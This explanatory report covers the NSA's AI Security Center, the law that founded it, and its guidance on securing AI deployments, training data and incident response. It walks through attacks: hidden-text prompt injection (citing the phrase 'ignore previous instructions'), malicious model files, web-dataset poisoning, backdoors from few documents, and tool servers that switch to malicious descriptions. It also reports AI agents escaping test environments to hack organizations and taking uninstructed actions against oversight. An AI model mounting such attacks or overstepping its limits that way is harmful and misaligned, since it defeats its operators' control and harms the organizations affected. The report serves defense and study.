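# The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center

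## What is the NSA's AI Security Center, and whom does it serve?

The Artificial Intelligence Security Center (the Center) is the part of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that works to protect AI systems from theft, sabotage and manipulation. Gen. Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it on 28 September 2023, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2024. In autumn 2026 the NSA renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center. Most of its visible output is guidance for organizations on how to deploy AI systems, protect the data that goes into them, and prepare for incidents.

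### Two missions and two groups of clients

The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence, which means intercepting other countries' communications and electronic emissions, and does cybersecurity, which means stopping other countries from doing the same to the United States. Press releases from the NSA (2026) classify both as cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. One officer runs both the agency and US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, and is therefore in charge of espionage, defense and attack, as the Associated Press pointed out in Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023).

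On the cybersecurity side, two groups of clients matter for the Center. One is the people who run national security systems, the US government computer systems that handle classified information or serve military and intelligence functions. These include networks that carry secret cables and the software in weapons, but not an ordinary payroll system at the Pentagon. The NSA's director is the national manager for all national security systems, whichever department owns them.

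The other group is the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies, offers these suppliers a filter against malicious internet addresses, help finding systems that attackers could reach from outside, and threat intelligence specific to their industry.

Both relationships existed before the Center did, and Nakasone based much of his case for it on them. Matishak reports in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that Nakasone argued the agency had "particular responsibilities" for AI security because it manages national security systems and already has extensive ties to the defense industry. MeriTalk also quotes him citing the agency's "threat insights," which are probably the best reason for giving the job to an intelligence agency. A civilian standards body can explain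 how an attack on an AI system works, while an agency that reads foreign communications may learn that a particular intelligence service is after a particular company's model.

The pairing also has a drawback. An agency that breaks into foreign systems may prefer to keep some flaws secret, because publishing a fix for a widely used kind of model closes the flaw for everyone, including the agency's targets.

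### The announcement of September 2023

Nakasone spoke at the National Press Club in Washington. Matishak reported that the NSA and Cyber Command had recently finished separate reviews of how they would use AI, and that one finding was a "clear need" to focus on AI security. According to the Associated Press account in Fortune, an NSA study had identified securing AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. Neither news report gives the evidence behind the finding.

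Nakasone argued from precedent that adversaries, who had stolen American intellectual property for decades, would now seek to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). He presented attacks on American AI systems as something the agency expected, but the NSA states on the Center's web page that adversaries already "are using and testing tools" against such systems.

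The Center was partly a reshuffle. It brought together AI security work that the NSA already had under way in various places, though none of the reports of the speech lists the pieces. Nakasone wanted it to become the agency's "focal point" for several things:

- drawing on foreign intelligence about threats to AI;
- contributing to best-practice guidelines, to methods for evaluating AI systems, and to risk frameworks (structured ways of deciding which dangers to deal with first);
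- promoting the secure adoption of AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base;
- helping industry "understand the threats against their intellectual property", as MeriTalk quotes him.

The last item goes beyond the agency's usual clients, because a company can own a valuable model without selling anything to the military. The partners he named were US industry, national laboratories, universities, the intelligence agencies, the Department of Defense and "select foreign partners".

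Clark, writing for the Pentagon's news service, opened by saying the Center would "oversee the development and integration" of AI in national security systems. That seems too broad, because everything Nakasone listed is advice, analysis or liaison, and nothing in the speech as reported gives the Center a say in which AI systems an agency builds or buys.

### What counts as AI security

Nakasone, whom Clark quotes, defined AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". The three examples that follow are invented, but each uses a known type of attack.

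Data poisoning is the altering of training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. For example, a contractor might train a model to recognize vehicles in aerial photographs, partly on images collected from the web. An attacker who controls some of the source sites could post pictures of missile launchers with a certain pattern on the roof, all labeled as buses. The finished model would do well on every ordinary test but classify any launcher with that pattern as a bus.

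Prompt injection can make an AI system do the wrong thing even if nobody has tampered with its training data. For example, an outsider might email an office assistant that is built on a language model and can read and send its owner's mail. The email contains a line telling the assistant to forward the owner's last ten attachments to an outside address. The assistant forwards them because language models cannot reliably separate their owner's instructions from other text they process.

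A model can reveal information to people who have no right to see it. For example, an agency might train a model further on its own reports so that staff can ask questions about them. Because models memorize part of what they train on, a user who isn't allowed to see some of those reports could get passages from them almost word for word by rephrasing a question enough times.

Security engineers usually classify harm to a computer system as a loss of confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system stays correct) or availability (it stays running). AI security in the full sense means protecting all three for an AI system, including its data, its weights and the infrastructure it runs on. Nakasone's formula fits the first two well but fits availability badly, because an attacker can flood a model with requests until it goes offline without changing what it has learned or extracting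 anything from it.

Theft of the model itself also fits awkwardly, and Nakasone addressed it separately, saying the country must ensure that "malicious foreign actors can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities". The most valuable target is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which encode everything the developer paid for in computing time, data and research. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough hardware can run the model without the developer's usage limits or monitoring, and can train it further to remove its refusals.

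A rival can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, someone trains one model on another's outputs, for instance by sending a commercial model a very large number of questions and using the answers as training data. This doesn't require a break-in, though the copy is usually imperfect.

### What Congress wrote

Congress wrote the Center into law when it was about fifteen months old. Section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, passed as part of that year's defense authorization act, orders the NSA's director to establish an Artificial Intelligence Security Center within 90 days. Since one already existed, the practical effect was to formalize it, as Federal News Network reported at the time. The text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, places the Center within the Cybersecurity Collaboration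 Center. It requires the Center to develop guidance to prevent or mitigate "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques, and to promote secure AI adoption among managers of national security systems and in the defense industrial base. It also allows any other functions the director considers appropriate.

Counter-AI means extracting information about an AI system's behavior or characteristics, or learning how to manipulate the system, in order to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system "or adjacent system". The definition therefore covers preparation for an attack as well as the attack itself. Someone who sends a model thousands of test questions to find out which phrasing gets past its safeguards is already engaged in counter-AI if the aim is to subvert the system. The reference to adjacent systems covers cases like the mail assistant above, where the attack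 damages the files and the mail server but not the model. The definition also includes availability, which Nakasone's formula omits.

Theft does not appear by name, but copying weights plausibly counts, since weights are a characteristic of the system and taking them breaches its confidentiality. Congress addressed theft again in a 2025 amendment, and presidential directives followed in June 2026, including Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

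The law names an audience for only one of the Center's two duties. The Center must promote secure adoption among the agency's two traditional groups of clients, but it can write guidance for anyone. In 2024 it had already published unclassified advice on deploying AI systems, which a hospital or a bank can read without being a client. The law does not mention AI developers, though a developer that sells to the Pentagon belongs to the defense industrial base. Federal News Network reported that officials wanted relationships with the leading AI companies to keep foreign states from tampering with their models or stealing their advances. Such relationships would need a basis other than Section 6504, which requires nothing of companies and gives the Center no power to inspect them or give them orders.

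By law, the director cannot close the Center until late December 2027, three years after enactment. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the reasons and covering the Center's effectiveness, its priority and the resources involved.

### The test bed that the Senate proposed

An earlier Senate version, from June 2024, would have given the Center a third duty. The draft, which the AGORA database reproduces as *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), contains the same definition of counter-AI and the same two duties, but it first requires the Center to make a research test bed available, at subsidized rates, to company and university researchers working on AI security. Researchers could have used a secure environment there to work on other companies' proprietary models if the vendors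 consented.

The test bed would have appealed to outside researchers, who can normally study a commercial model only as customers do, by typing something in and reading what comes out. Some of the questions that matter most for security, such as whether someone planted a hidden behavior during training, are much harder to answer that way. The draft would have let the NSA restrict publication only as far as necessary to protect classified information or the vendors' proprietary information, which addressed the usual objection that a secretive agency would stop researchers from publishing. Other federal agencies could have used the test bed at cost.

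The weakness of the draft's test bed was that it relied on vendors' consent, and a company that suspected a serious flaw in its own model would have had good reason to decline. The draft did little to address this. It required the director to set up mechanisms for access, "including potential contractual incentives", where vendors had volunteered their models. Even so, a subsidized test bed with a few willing vendors would have let the Center find out whether its advice works. The enacted law omits the test bed and the provisions on access to models, and neither text explains the change. The director could still build a test bed under the clause on other functions, but the law doesn't require it.

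The draft also required the Center to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian standards agency. That requirement was also dropped, but with less effect. In October 2026, the Center and the institute's successor were among the bodies that jointly released guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI models, according to the NSA (2026).

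### A new name and an unsettled place in the agency

The NSA almost certainly renamed the center because of an executive order. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 29 September, President Donald Trump directed all executive departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The menu on the NSA's website still listed the Artificial Intelligence Security Center on a press release dated 1 October, but listed the Super Intelligence Security Center on one dated 20 October. Neither release explains the change, so the link to the order is inferred from the timing.

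The new name covers the same subject. Superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but the October release applies the term to models that organizations already test and use. Some federal agencies still write "AI". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, so the unit that Section 6504 protects still has its old name in law.

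A reorganization of the whole NSA could matter more. In September 2026 Gen. Joshua Rudd, the agency's director, told staff of a plan to replace its existing directorates with five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. The account in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) came from unnamed sources, and the NSA did not respond to a request for comment. Rudd had started a 30-day period for carrying out the changes, and a former official expected the new centers to be fully operational by January 2027. In *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*, Otto (2026) reported that Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, called the overhaul "probably necessary" and said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out.

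The mission center for AI and the Center are easy to confuse. Matishak's article does not describe what the AI mission center will do or whether it will absorb the Center, but it reports that the fate of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear. This matters because the law requires the NSA to establish the Center within that unit. Section 6504 restricts closing the Center but does not mention moving it, so it is unclear whether a transfer to either the AI or the cybersecurity mission center would need new legislation. On 20 October, after Rudd's 30 days should have run out, the NSA website still listed the Center under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, though a website menu is weak evidence of how an agency is organized, especially during a reorganization.

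Little is publicly known about the Center's leadership and size. Matishak reported that Nakasone did not specify at the launch who would lead it or how large it might grow. Section 6504 sets no staffing level and authorizes no sum of money. The NSA keeps its total budget and headcount secret, so published figures for a single unit are unlikely. Section 6504 requires an account of the Center's resources only in the report to the intelligence committees before any closure.

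## How does the 2024 guidance say to deploy an AI system securely?

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is an eleven-page list of measures for organizations that run AI systems built by someone else. According to MeriTalk, it was the Center's first release and came out in April 2024, six and a half months after Nakasone's speech. The Center wrote it with the FBI, the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian bodies in the United States defend their networks.

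### Readers and limits of scope

In its press release, the NSA (2024) named its two usual groups of clients as the intended readers. But the guidance itself covers any organization that runs an externally developed AI system on its own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat and the stakes are high. A hospital that runs such a system on its own servers would qualify.

The 2024 guidance does not apply to organizations that use AI systems deployed by others, such as a law firm whose staff use a commercial chatbot through a browser. That probably excludes most organizations that use AI. The guidance expands the deployment and operation chapters of a 2023 international document, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, and the agencies refer readers to that document for advice on designing and developing systems.

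A hypothetical defense contractor that makes hydraulic parts for aircraft fits the guidance's scope well. It has decades of drawings, test reports and supplier datasheets. It downloads a free language model from a public repository, installs it on its own server and connects it to an index of these documents so that engineers can ask questions about them in plain English. An attacker might tamper with the model file, find an interface that someone left open, or plant a malicious prompt in one of the documents.

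### Securing the surroundings

The first group of measures concerns the computers and people around the model. The agencies want one person to answer for the security of the AI system and for the organization's cybersecurity in general. This guards against a common weakness, in which data scientists set up a server that nobody in the IT department knows to patch. The agencies also want operators to require the system's main developer to provide a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system and how. A contractor that buys a system can write this requirement into the contract, but one that downloads a free model has no contract and often nobody to ask for a threat model.

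On architecture, the contractor should protect the boundary between the AI system and the rest of its network, keep a catalog of trusted data sources to guard against data poisoning, and follow "zero trust" principles. Under zero trust, the system checks every request, even those from users and machines inside the company network, so an intruder who has taken over a receptionist's laptop still can't query the drawings.

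The advice on configuration gives the most protection against a tampered model file. The contractor should run the model in a sandbox, a walled-off environment that can reach only the files and connections the operator grants it. A firewall should block every connection not on an allow list, so that code hidden in the model file can't contact its author's machine. The guidance also recommends phishing-resistant logins to protect against stolen passwords, encryption in transit to prevent eavesdropping, encryption on disk (with the keys in separate hardware) to protect stored data from theft, and manufacturers' updates to address known flaws in chips.

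The agencies advise operators to assume that their network has been breached or will be. The contractor should be able to detect an intruder quickly, block a suspect user at once and, in a major incident, cut all incoming connections to the model.

Nearly all of this is ordinary cybersecurity applied to a new kind of server, so the contractor's IT staff already know how to do most of it. The agencies marked many of the measures with codes from the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a baseline that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommend to every organization. Several of the unmarked measures are specific to AI, including scanning model files for malicious code, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model fail) and cleaning the text that goes into a model.

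### The tampered model file

Loading a model file can be enough to run an attacker's code. Many developers save models with pickle, a storage format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file is in effect a small program that Python runs to rebuild the saved model, as Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025). This program can call almost any function, including one that passes commands to the operating system. Researchers have found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, with code that stole credentials or gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded them.

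The agencies recommend several checks, and each catches something different:

- **Signatures and checksums.** A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes it. The contractor compares its copy's fingerprint with the one the developer published. This exposes tampering on the way from the developer to the contractor, but it is useless if the attacker published the model, because the fingerprint will match.
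- **Inspection in a separate zone.** The agencies advise against running a downloaded model "right away in the enterprise environment". Staff should first open it in an isolated development area, where hidden code has little to steal.
- **Scanners.** These look for function calls that an honest model shouldn't need. The agencies recommend them "if and when available".

The caution about scanners was justified. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, one by calling functions missing from the scanners' lists and the other by calling listed functions indirectly. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a stricter loader that permits only a short list of functions. It is safer, but it could not load at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 popular repositories the researchers examined. Their own tool analyzes a library's source code to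 identify which functions its models legitimately need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test set and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

A simpler answer is to use the safetensors format, which stores only the values of the weights and so contains no program to run. The 2024 guidance mentions safetensors only as an example of a file to encrypt. A recommendation to prefer it would have been more useful. Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025 that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files.

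A contractor that picks a safetensors file, checks its signature and opens it in an isolated zone has dealt with this attack about as well as anyone can. The model may still have harmful behavior trained into its weights, which a file scanner can't detect. The agencies advise adversarial testing after any modification and archiving each release so that the operator can return to the last good version. However, a tester who doesn't know what triggers a hidden behavior may never set it off.

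### The exposed interface

Other programs reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that accepts questions and returns answers. Suppose an engineer at the contractor opens the API to the whole network without a password for an afternoon's trial, then forgets to close it. A misconfigured router also exposes it to the internet. Anyone who finds it can ask for the test results on any part.

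The agencies' main remedies are authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which decides what that caller may do. Either would turn the stranger away, and so would the firewall at the system's boundary. Monitoring is the fallback if all three fail. The agencies want operators to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to set alerts for very frequent or repetitive queries, which may come from someone copying out the collection or probing the model automatically.

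These measures can block the attack almost completely, since web developers have dealt with unprotected interfaces for decades. The access controls govern who may use the model, but the agencies do not explicitly say that a search tool should also check whether the person asking has permission to see each document it retrieves. Without that check, an engineer on one aircraft program could read summaries of another program's drawings.

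The same mistake has reappeared in newer software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which doesn't name the Center, reports that many implementations "omit authentication entirely". The agency advises organizations to scan their own networks regularly for open MCP servers. Such scans would also have found the engineer's forgotten test if the tool had used MCP.

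### Running the system

After a short passage on protecting model weights, the last group of measures covers daily operation. Access should depend on a person's role or, preferably, on more specific attributes. Administrators should work from dedicated computers, so that a phishing email opened on an ordinary laptop doesn't give the attacker control of the model. Staff training is meant to reduce the same risk. Outside experts should try to break into the system before it goes live, because the people who built it tend to overlook their own mistakes.

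Updating a model takes more care than updating most software, because a new version may answer the same questions differently even if nothing else on the server has changed. The agencies therefore recommend fully evaluating the model's accuracy, performance and security with each update. Operators should also watch for data drift, a gradual change in the inputs, which could be a sign of compromise.

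The guidance recommends backing up logs in storage that nobody can alter, so that an intruder can't erase traces of the intrusion. It also recommends deleting leftover models and encryption keys beyond recovery once a process that exposes them has finished.

### The malicious prompt

The third attack gets past most of these defenses. A supplier sends the contractor a datasheet that includes an instruction in white text on a white background. It tells any AI system reading the datasheet to report that a seal withstands twice its true pressure limit. The contractor adds the datasheet to its index. Months later, an engineer asks whether the seal suits a new pump, the tool retrieves the datasheet, and the model gives the false figure.

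This is prompt injection, like the email that tricked the office assistant in the earlier example. Authentication doesn't help, because the engineer is authorized to ask. Checksums on the model don't help because the model is unaltered, and the firewall doesn't help because no data leaves the building.

The 2024 text mentions prompt injection by name once, as an example of malicious input. It says operators should reduce such input by validating and sanitizing everything that goes into the model. Sanitizing means removing or neutralizing suspicious parts of an input. It could remove the white text here, but it would miss the same instruction written as an ordinary sentence in a footnote.

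In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the agencies behind the guidance, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* why prompt injection may never have a complete fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database can't mistake one for the other. A language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text and only predicts what comes next. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" fails because an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways.

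He recommends assuming that outsiders can always trick the model into misusing its privileges, and limiting the damage with ordinary software rules that the model cannot override. One such rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is reading. If the contractor let its model send email, the model would lose that ability while it read a supplier's datasheet.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks work. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt generally counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

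Even at the lowest success rate, 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The study is better evidence that the weakness affected models from different developers than of how often an attack would succeed today.

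### What later guidance adds for agents

The 2024 guidance does not discuss AI agents, which are systems that use a model to choose and carry out actions with little human involvement. In spring 2026, the NSA and five of the six partner agencies, all except the FBI, covered agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They repeat much of the earlier advice on cleaning inputs, but now write that such controls can "partially mitigate" common risks. They put more weight on limiting what an agent can do after someone has manipulated it.

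One of the agencies' scenarios involves a purchasing agent with broad access to an organization's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. To reduce this risk, the agencies recommend giving the agent only the privileges its task requires, using credentials that expire when the job ends, and requiring human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

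They also advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that works with the contractor's military drawings. Many companies will probably ignore this advice, because the tasks most worth automating are often sensitive.

The NSA's MCP guidance also describes an attack that a contractor would miss even with a careful inspection before deployment. Researchers connected an assistant to a messaging service and to a malicious tool server. The server presented a harmless tool description at installation, switched to a malicious one after its second use, and got the assistant to expose the user's messages. The NSA recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted, running tools in sandboxes and logging each call. It also suggests scanning outputs for forbidden keywords, which has the weakness that David C described.

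The 2026 documents fill much of the gap for agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK agency urged similar controls again that August. The documents are less useful to the engineer with the false pressure figure, because the search tool takes no actions to restrict. Their most relevant advice for that case is to make the system show where its answer came from and to check critical facts against several sources, which in practice means the engineer has to open the test report.

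### Whether organizations follow it

The 2024 guidance does not bind private companies. The agencies worded it as advice, supplied it "as is" and without warranty, and left organizations to adapt it to their own circumstances. A customer can make any part of it a contractual obligation. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), meant mainly for organizations that train or test agents, is also expressly voluntary.

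Health-ISAC's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) went out the day after the NSA guidance was published and advised members of this health-sector security network to become familiar with it. Later guidance on AI supply chains from the NSA and its allies lists the document as related reading, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. This shows that the document circulated, but not that anyone changed a configuration because of it.

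Indirect evidence suggests that practice falls short of the guidance. Developers who followed the 2024 text carefully would have avoided both the pickle files on Hugging Face and the MCP servers without authentication. But these lapses show how AI developers behave in general, and a defense contractor with a professional security team may do much better.

Voluntary advice may also fall short because the contractor pays for the isolated zone, the outside testers and the extra staff time, while much of the harm from stolen drawings would fall on the military. A binding rule could correct that, but it might also keep an outdated method in place. For example, if the government had made the April 2024 guidance compulsory, companies might still have to prove to auditors that they filter their prompts.

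## How does the later guidance protect data and prepare for incidents?

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) came a year after the deployment guidance and covers the data that AI systems learn from and work with. It has the same authors as the 2024 text, minus Canada's cybersecurity agency. A press release from the NSA (2025) is dated 22 May. The guidance is meant for organizations that use AI in their daily work, including defense suppliers, owners of national security systems, civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Data matters to security because a model learns its decision rules from it, so anyone who can change the data can change the rules.

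### Three risks to data

Suppose the contractor that makes hydraulic parts now trains a model to spot cracked seals in photographs. Some of the photographs are its own, some come from a supplier, and the rest from a public dataset collected from the web. The agencies divide the risks to such data into three areas.

The data supply chain is the whole route data takes to the contractor. If the supplier's staff mislabeled a batch of photographs, by accident or on purpose, the contractor's model will learn the mistake, and any later model built on it may inherit it.

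Maliciously modified data includes data poisoning. For example, someone with access to the contractor's files might relabel pictures of cracked seals as sound. The agencies also put some other faults under this heading, such as missing descriptions of the data, unrepresentative samples and duplicates, even though these can occur without an attacker.

Data drift occurs when live data comes to differ from the data the model was trained on. If the contractor buys a new camera or starts making seals from a darker rubber, the model performs worse because its training data included no such pictures.

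### From provenance records to deletion

The contractor should first record where each photograph came from and what has happened to it since. The agencies recommend an append-only record, in which staff can add entries but can't alter old ones. If someone permanently crops a photograph, staff add the cropped version as a new entry. The record addresses the supply chain risk mostly after bad data has caused harm. If the model starts passing cracked seals and the bad labels all trace back to one supplier, the contractor can remove that supplier's photographs and retrain on the rest.

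The contractor also stores a cryptographic hash of each file, a fingerprint like the checksums in the 2024 guidance. Rechecking the hash catches malicious changes as well as corruption from failing disks. But an intruder who can write to the database can replace both the photograph and its hash.

Digital signatures make that intruder's changes detectable. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature for the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, the intruder can't produce a valid signature for an altered photograph. The agencies want someone to sign the original data, and they want anyone who revises it to sign the revision, using algorithms that should withstand quantum computers. They also want operators to check the database's certificate at each training run, and to abort the run and audit the database if the check fails. A technician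 with a valid key can still sign false labels, but the signature will show whose key was used.

Encryption, access control and deletion mainly keep data secret, although the three risk areas mostly concern whether the data is correct. Encryption makes a stolen copy unreadable. Access control limits who can read or change the photographs, which reduces both theft and poisoning by insiders. The agencies add that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. A summary that the contractor's search tool makes of a restricted drawing would then also be restricted, which partly fills a gap in the 2024 text.

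Secure deletion protects against data theft from discarded equipment. Before a drive leaves service, the contractor overwrites the data or destroys the key that decrypts it. Neither step removes what a model has memorized. For that risk, the agencies mention differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise so that nobody can learn much about any single record. The noise can make the model less accurate.

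### A web address changes hands

Public image datasets are often too large or too legally risky to distribute as files, so the curator publishes a list of web addresses, each with a caption, and each user downloads the images separately.

Suppose one entry pairs an address on a small seal maker's website with the caption "new hydraulic seal". The company closes and stops paying for its domain name. An attacker buys the name and puts a photo of a cracked seal at the old address. The curator's list hasn't changed, but the next contractor to use it will train a model on a photo of a cracked seal captioned as new. Security researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different content at the same address.

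A stored hash exposes the change in three steps:

1. When the curator collects the original picture, it computes the hash, which begins, say, 7c41, and publishes it next to the address and caption.
2. The contractor downloads whatever is at the address now and computes the hash of that file, which begins e09b.
3. The two values differ, so the contractor's software discards the picture.

The attacker can't alter the photograph to make its hash match, because with a modern hash function that would take an impossible amount of computing. Owning the domain doesn't help either, because the published hash is in the curator's list.

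However, a matching hash shows only that the contractor has the same picture the curator had. If the attacker had bought the domain and replaced the picture before the curator's visit, the curator would have hashed the replacement, and every later check would pass. The agencies therefore also ask curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained nothing malicious when they published it. Nobody can inspect hundreds of millions of pictures by hand, so this certification would depend on automated filters.

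### What the attack cost in 2022 and 2023

The agencies' account of this attack closely follows *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). They investigated whether an attacker could get bad examples into a training set. Most earlier research had assumed this was possible and studied the effects. They checked the domains in ten public datasets and found that an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each for $60 a year or less. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million captioned images, 0.01% is roughly 40,000 images.

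To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six of each dataset's expired domains and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The researchers poisoned nothing themselves, because they returned an error message instead of pictures.

They then tested the effect on a model of their own. Since an attacker who owns a domain can't edit the captions, they looked for pictures whose existing captions suited the attack and whose domains would cost $1,000 in total. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 such pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. Another version made an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

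The researchers also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner served advertisements.

Strict hash checks can discard harmless images, which may be why curators have been slow to adopt them. An image's hash changes even if a website only resizes or recompresses it. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's images differed measurably from the originals, and the researchers found nothing malicious in the domains they sampled. By that count, a strict hash check would have discarded about 45% of the dataset to stop an attack that nobody had observed. Six of the ten datasets adopted the researchers' recommended checks, but three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Two older datasets of faces did publish hashes, but nearly all the third-party download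 tools for them did not check the hashes.

Carlini and colleagues described a second attack, frontrunning, which needs only a few minutes' control of a page. Wikipedia publishes a copy of itself twice a month, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore work out roughly when the software will reach an article, then insert a false statement just before it does. A volunteer may remove the statement minutes later, but it stays in the published copy. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They recommend copying articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them, though they concede that it is harder to stop edits that look valid to a human reviewer.

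Data crawled directly from the web has no curator and no original version to hash. The agencies suggest, for example, trusting a caption only if many websites pair it with the same image. They advise organizations not to use crawled data for now if they can't vet it properly.

Most organizations don't crawl the web themselves, but they use models whose developers did. The agencies recommend that these organizations get a formal certification from the developer that the training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a much weaker guarantee, because a developer can sign honestly and still have missed compromised data. The agencies describe filtering at this scale as "a best-effort endeavor".

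### How few poisoned documents are enough

Carlini and colleagues reported poison as a share of the dataset, but later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, and the result may not hold for much larger models or subtler behavior.

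Even so, it weakens the case for one of the agencies' remedies. If only a few samples are poisoned, the agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" them, so that the model forgets what it learned from the poisoned ones. If a roughly fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model whatever the size of its training set, extra clean data will help much less than one would expect.

The agencies also recommend using software to remove statistically unusual data before training, and combining the answers of several models so that poisoned data in one can't determine the result. Filtering works best on clumsy attacks, since a careful attacker will write documents that look ordinary. Combining models helps only if they were trained on different data.

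### Drift or attack?

When a model gets worse, its operator needs to know whether the data has drifted or someone has tampered with it. The agencies suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a slow decline is probably drift and an abrupt change is probably an attack.

The speed of a model's decline is a reasonable first clue to whether drift or an attack caused it, but it can mislead. One of the agencies' examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometers, could ruin a model's answers overnight without any attacker. An attacker could also cause a slow decline by adding a few false labels a week. A backdoor may cause no decline at all, so steady accuracy is poor evidence that the training data was clean.

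Operators should check for drift by statistically comparing live inputs with the training data. The agencies want continuous monitoring where mistakes are dangerous, as in health care. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on current data. But each retraining gives attackers another chance to poison the data, so new data and user feedback need the same protection as the original training set.

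### When the AI system is the source of the trouble

The deployment and data guidance mostly addresses outside attackers, but also covers insiders and ordinary decay. In October 2026, the Center, by then renamed, helped write guidance about AI agents that overstep their limits without anyone telling them to. The Center wrote NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with CISA and NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

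The NSA announced the guidance on 20 October, but it was already public on the 16th, when CyberScoop covered it. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, linked it to disclosures that summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies that their models had left test environments and hacked real organizations.

The agencies define a control incident as one or more AI agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, which may define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a malicious datasheet tricks an agent into sending out the contractor's files, the agencies would not count this as a control incident, because the attacker gave the instruction. The same applies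 to a deliberately planted backdoor. If the agent sends the files without any such prompting, it is a control incident. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

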